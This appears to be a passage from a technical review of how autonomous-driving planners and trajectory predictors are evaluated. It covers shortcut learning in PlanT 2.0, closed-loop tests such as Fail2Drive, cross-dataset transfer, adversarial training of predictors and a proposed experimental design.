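Finally, developers can tune a model to a test set that it never trains on. When they compare several versions on the same scenes and keep the best, they select partly for luck. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points too high on average, and that advantage will disappear on new scenes. An early CARLA leaderboard guarded against this by testing planners on secret routes in two secret towns. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), none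 of the public validation sets reliably predicted the results there, although differences between the towns may be part of the reason.

### What PlanT 2.0 learned from a single expert

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner whose shortcuts are easy to find. It receives a coarse road map and a list of nearby objects with their positions, dimensions, directions and speeds, rather than camera images. The team could therefore move or delete an object by editing the list.

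PlanT 2.0 was trained on about 500,000 samples of successful driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drives with exact information from the CARLA simulator. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one dangerous scenario each, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 out of 100, the best result for a learned planner at the time. PDM-Lite scored 97.0.

The team then altered scenes and looked at what the planner intended to do:

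| Change to the scene | What PlanT 2.0 planned | Probable cause in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane, or to the right of the planner's lane | To steer as if the site blocked its own lane | Obstacles varied too little |
| Cones removed, leaving the large warning sign | To drive into the sign | Every site had cones |
| Vehicle placed closer to the site | The usual gradual lane change, which hit the site | PDM-Lite always changed lanes in the same way |
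| Vehicle turned by 10 to 15 degrees or more, with oncoming traffic | To drive on at normal speed | PDM-Lite turned out only when the road was clear |
| Vehicle placed less than 6 metres from a parked car about to pull out | To drive at 36 km/h | No car pulled out that late |

Turning the vehicle had this effect in all four obstacle scenarios the team tested. In the demonstrations, the road was always clear once a vehicle had started to turn out, so PlanT 2.0 learned to treat the vehicle's angle as a sign that overtaking was safe. Once it had begun to overtake, it continued even when traffic approached. Training with small random shifts and rotations of the vehicle reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

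The parked-car scenario shows how a shortcut can lead a planner into a situation it has never seen. CARLA uses a distinctive arrangement of parked cars in this scenario, and PlanT 2.0 learned to brake in response to it, before any car had moved. But when the parked car pulls out depends on the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delayed it. When the car did pull out, the ego vehicle was closer to it than in any demonstration, and the planner accelerated into it.

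Other failures also came from the demonstrations. PlanT 2.0 sometimes grazed obstacles because PDM-Lite passed them with hardly any margin, and it often kept accelerating after a collision because the demonstrations contained only successful driving. However, it hit roadside fences because its input left them out, so more varied demonstrations would not have helped.

Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain the planner on more varied driving, so their evidence for the explanation is that the planner's mistakes match the gaps in its training data. Several of the examples also come from a single altered scene. The match is still convincing for the angle and the cones, where the planner reacted to exactly the feature that had been a reliable signal in training.

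It is less clear whether PlanT 2.0 also memorised places. On 20 long routes in a simulated town, it scored 28.6 when trained with data from that town and 13.4 when trained without it. However, the town supplied almost 40% of the data, and the team replaced that share by repeating the remaining samples, so the lower score could reflect less variety as well as an unfamiliar town. The team also used these routes to compare versions of the planner, so 28.6 may be slightly too high.

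### Changing one thing in a closed-loop test

The altered scenes showed only what PlanT 2.0 planned. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) ran planners on paired CARLA routes to see what happens when they carry out their plans. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other changes a single aspect of it. The changes fall into 17 new classes.

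The success rates of seven learned planners were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. PlanT 2.0's fell from 85% to 58%. An extended version of PDM-Lite succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were passable. The closed-loop tests confirmed that PlanT 2.0 depended on cones. In a construction scenario, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed and the warning sign stayed. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

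In the new scenes, the four best planners' combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell by 7% when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed a new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Apparently, the planners had learned a fairly general rule for slowing down but had learned to avoid obstacles mainly when these resembled the ones in training. Real-world planners trained on more varied data may do better, since the CARLA simulator offers few kinds of obstacle to learn from.

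Most of this had not shown up on Bench2Drive, because planners train on the same scenarios it tests. Their training data also includes the benchmark's towns, so *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark.

### High scores without seeing the traffic

A test can reward shortcuts even if its scenes are new. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images of the DrivoR planner with stored data from earlier drives through the same place. The altered planner had information about the road and its own motion, but not about the current traffic or the colour of the traffic lights.

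| Test | With cameras | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, ordinary test | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM, hard test (navhard) | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine, with extra vehicles inserted | 53.8 | 28.1 |

In NAVSIM's short simulations, the vehicle's initial speed and acceleration often show that the recorded driver was already braking. The planner could keep braking without detecting the reason. It also drove more slowly, which avoided some conflicts. On Bench2Drive, the vehicle starts from a standstill and drives for longer, so these cues help less. A better score on navhard is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds better to dangerous traffic.

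Löwens and colleagues also checked whether the camera-based DrivoR had memorised locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test, removing two CARLA towns made almost no difference. Memorised locations therefore cannot explain much of DrivoR's performance.

### Predictors on another dataset

Testing a predictor on data that another company recorded and selected is a comparable test. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three predictors separately on Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, then tested each version on both. They gave the two datasets the same format, with 5 seconds of history, 4.1 seconds to forecast and the same map elements. EP-Q, their own small predictor, describes paths as smooth polynomial curves instead of lists of points. The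 table gives the final error, in metres, of the closest of six predicted paths.

| Predictor | Parameters | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| EP-Q | 0.3 million | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

When tested on Argoverse 2, QCNet and Forecast-MAE made final-position errors over 70% larger if they had trained on Waymo data instead of Argoverse 2 data, although the Waymo set had more than twice as many examples. In the usual test, with training and testing both on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the least accurate of the three models, but it was marginally the most accurate when all three had trained on Waymo. QCNet was at a disadvantage in that comparison because memory limits forced the team to simplify its Waymo training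 scenes.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training on Waymo, the larger dataset, gave poorer generalisation, because errors grew more when predictors trained on Waymo were tested on Argoverse 2 than in the reverse case. EP-Q's average error with a single path rose from 0.82 to 1.46 metres when it moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2, but went from 1.16 to 1.14 metres when it moved the other way. Part of that difference arises because the Argoverse 2 scenes are harder, an effect that can be removed by comparing predictors on the same test scenes. On Argoverse 2, the version trained on Waymo made errors 26% larger than the version trained on Argoverse 2. On Waymo, the version trained on Argoverse 2 made errors 39% larger than the version trained on Waymo. By this measure, EP-Q transferred poorly in both directions, and slightly worse from the smaller dataset.

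One proposed explanation is that a longer history made Waymo's scenes easier to predict. The makers of both datasets searched for moments when a road user does something hard to predict. Waymo's scenes normally provide 1.1 seconds of history, and extending this to 5 seconds may have moved many of those moments into the predictor's input. The dataset would then contain the same difficult events, but the predictor would no longer have to forecast many of them. Differences in measurement noise are another possible explanation. The study tested neither explanation with a controlled experiment.

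How well a predictor transfers from one dataset to another may depend more on their similarity than on their size. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets and measured how much the summaries differed between each pair of datasets. Across 552 combinations of training and test data, predictors transferred better between datasets with similar summaries. A developer could use such a measure to choose a test set that differs sufficiently from the training data.

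### Training against altered histories

Some researchers try to make predictors more robust by training them on the most misleading inputs they can construct. In an adversarial attack of this kind, a vehicle's recorded history changes slightly, as if its driver were weaving within the lane to deceive the predictor. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, combined four measures:

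1. Search for the small change in the history that causes the largest forecast error.
2. Train on both the altered and the original history, with the recorded future as the right answer.
3. Penalise the predictor if the two histories lead to very different internal representations.
4. Add varied but physically possible versions of the recorded movements.

They tested the method on nuScenes with the AgentFormer predictor. The table gives the average displacement error, in metres, of the closest of five predicted paths.

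| Training | Original histories | Altered by up to 0.5 m | Altered by up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Altered histories only | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| All four measures | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

Training only on altered histories raised the error on ordinary data by 35%, while using all four measures raised it by about 3%. These figures come from training against changes of up to 0.5 metres. Training against larger changes added another 0.04 metres to the error. Restoring ordinary examples had also helped Waymo's planners. Cao and colleagues then connected AgentFormer to a planner. Under attack, the ordinary version of AgentFormer led to ten collisions and the robust version to none.

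*Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 survey by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, confirms that this kind of training often worsens forecasts from unaltered histories. More varied ordinary data may provide some protection without such training. In *STEP* (2025), three of four predictors lost less accuracy under attack when trained on Argoverse 2 than when trained on a smaller set of roundabout recordings.

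Accuracy on ordinary data does not guarantee robustness. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares several models that were almost equally accurate on unaltered intersection data but differed in their sensitivity to altered inputs. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that many defences fail against stronger attacks, so they instead calculate how far a pedestrian's past trajectory can change before a guarantee on the forecast no longer holds.

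Even a guarantee of that kind covers only small changes to familiar histories. Learning to ignore a half-metre wobble doesn't teach a predictor how to handle a car that crosses three lanes. The predictor may even detect the start of that swerve later if it has learned to discount small sideways movements. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

### Why one score should not choose both sets

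Developers often use the same score to pick both the training scenes and the hard test set. This makes the model's improvement look larger than it is, because the test omits the dangers that the score misses.

Suppose a planner crashes in 20% of 1,000 dangerous scenes, and a score based on time to collision flags 300 of them. Training on similar flagged scenes halves the crash rate in those 300 and changes nothing in the other 700. A test on only the flagged scenes shows a 50% improvement, but over all 1,000 scenes, crashes fall from 200 to 170, a 15% improvement. If the planner also becomes slightly worse in the 700 unflagged scenes because it no longer trains on scenes like them, crashing in 22% of them, the overall improvement is only 8%.

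Errors in the score add to the problem. If the score favours scenes with jittery tracks, a predictor may learn to reproduce the jitter, and doing so will improve its results on a test chosen by the same score.

In *SAIL*, the error and risk scores gave almost entirely different sets of scenes, and sets chosen by other scores overlap just as little. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, held out about 15% of 45,000 Waymo scenes for testing in three different ways. The test sets chosen by safety score and by number of irrelevant road users shared only 1% of their combined scenes. Each of these two sets shared 9% with the third, which contained unusual road layouts. That is close to the 8% that two random selections would share.

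The table shows how the average results of five predictors changed between familiar scenes and the held-back ones. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path.

| Held-back scenes | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +1% | 0% |
| Most irrelevant road users, which the team then removed | +21% | −22% |
| Highest safety score | +11% | +26% |
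| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

Of the three special sets, the one with the highest safety scores had the smallest rise in final error but the only rise in collisions. Developers who tested on different sets could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The changes do not measure overfitting directly, because the held-back scenes may be harder, as they probably were in SafeShift. Each predictor was also trained only once per split, so the results do not show how much they would vary by chance.

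A difficulty score can also fail to show that a scene is unfamiliar to the model. *LongComp* (2025) withheld combinations of circumstances from the training data of the predictor MTR in two ways. Errors on the withheld scenes rose by 5.0% in one setting and 14.7% in the other, although the change in difficulty, measured with a Kalman filter, was similar in both.

### A test that could separate learning from fitting

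A convincing experiment would train the same planner or predictor on two mixes, natural and upsampled, and then look for gains that the choice of scenes cannot explain. It would need these steps:

1. Before training, choose whole kinds of event to withhold, such as objects falling off vehicles. Remove them from the logs, the generated scenes and the scenes used for tuning.
2. Train several copies on each mix, with equal computing power. Train further copies with the withheld events included, to show how well the model could do with practice.
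3. Test all copies on scenes chosen by the training score, on scenes chosen by an unrelated score and on the withheld events.
4. Test them on another dataset and on a random sample of ordinary driving.
5. Vary one detail at a time in each scene, including the danger itself. A planner that swerves around cones should stop doing so when the cones stand beside the road.
6. Report every group of scenes separately, with its uncertainty, and keep one test set unopened until all choices are final.

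If the model improved only on scenes chosen by the training score, that would indicate that it had fit the scenes that score selects. If it also improved on scenes chosen by other scores, but not on withheld events, it would have become better at familiar dangers. A gain on withheld events that persisted under the small changes in step 5 would be good evidence of a more general skill, provided that ordinary driving did not get worse.

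Each group must have enough scenes to detect a change in the crash rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level, a developer needs roughly 430 independent scenes per planner. Many hard sets have ten or twenty scenes of each kind. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Diffusion Planner failed in 13% of the avoidable scenes on one platform and Flow Planner in 18%, but the 95% intervals overlapped, running from 8% to 20% and from 8% to 28%.

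Published studies cover most parts of the design, but separately:

| Part of the test | Studies that include it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld kinds of event | Zheng and colleagues; *LongComp*; Gerstenecker and colleagues (Fail2Drive) | Whether upsampling other dangers would help |
| Different selection scores | Navarro and colleagues | Whether training on one score's extremes helps with another's |
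| Another dataset or benchmark | Yao and colleagues; Westny and colleagues; Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Which kinds of danger transfer |
| Random sample of ordinary driving | Bronstein and colleagues | Performance outside Waymo's logs |
| One change at a time | Gerstenecker and colleagues (PlanT 2.0 and Fail2Drive) | Whether real-world planners fail in the same way |
| Variation between training runs | Bronstein and colleagues; Gerstenecker and colleagues (PlanT 2.0) | Uncertainty for each kind of event |

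Bronstein and colleagues varied the priority given to hard scenes, but they used the same score to choose the hard scenes for training and testing. Fail2Drive contains new kinds of events, but the planners tested on it differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of upsampling. Training one planner separately on each of Waymo's two mixes and testing both versions on paired routes like Fail2Drive's would close much of this gap in the evidence.
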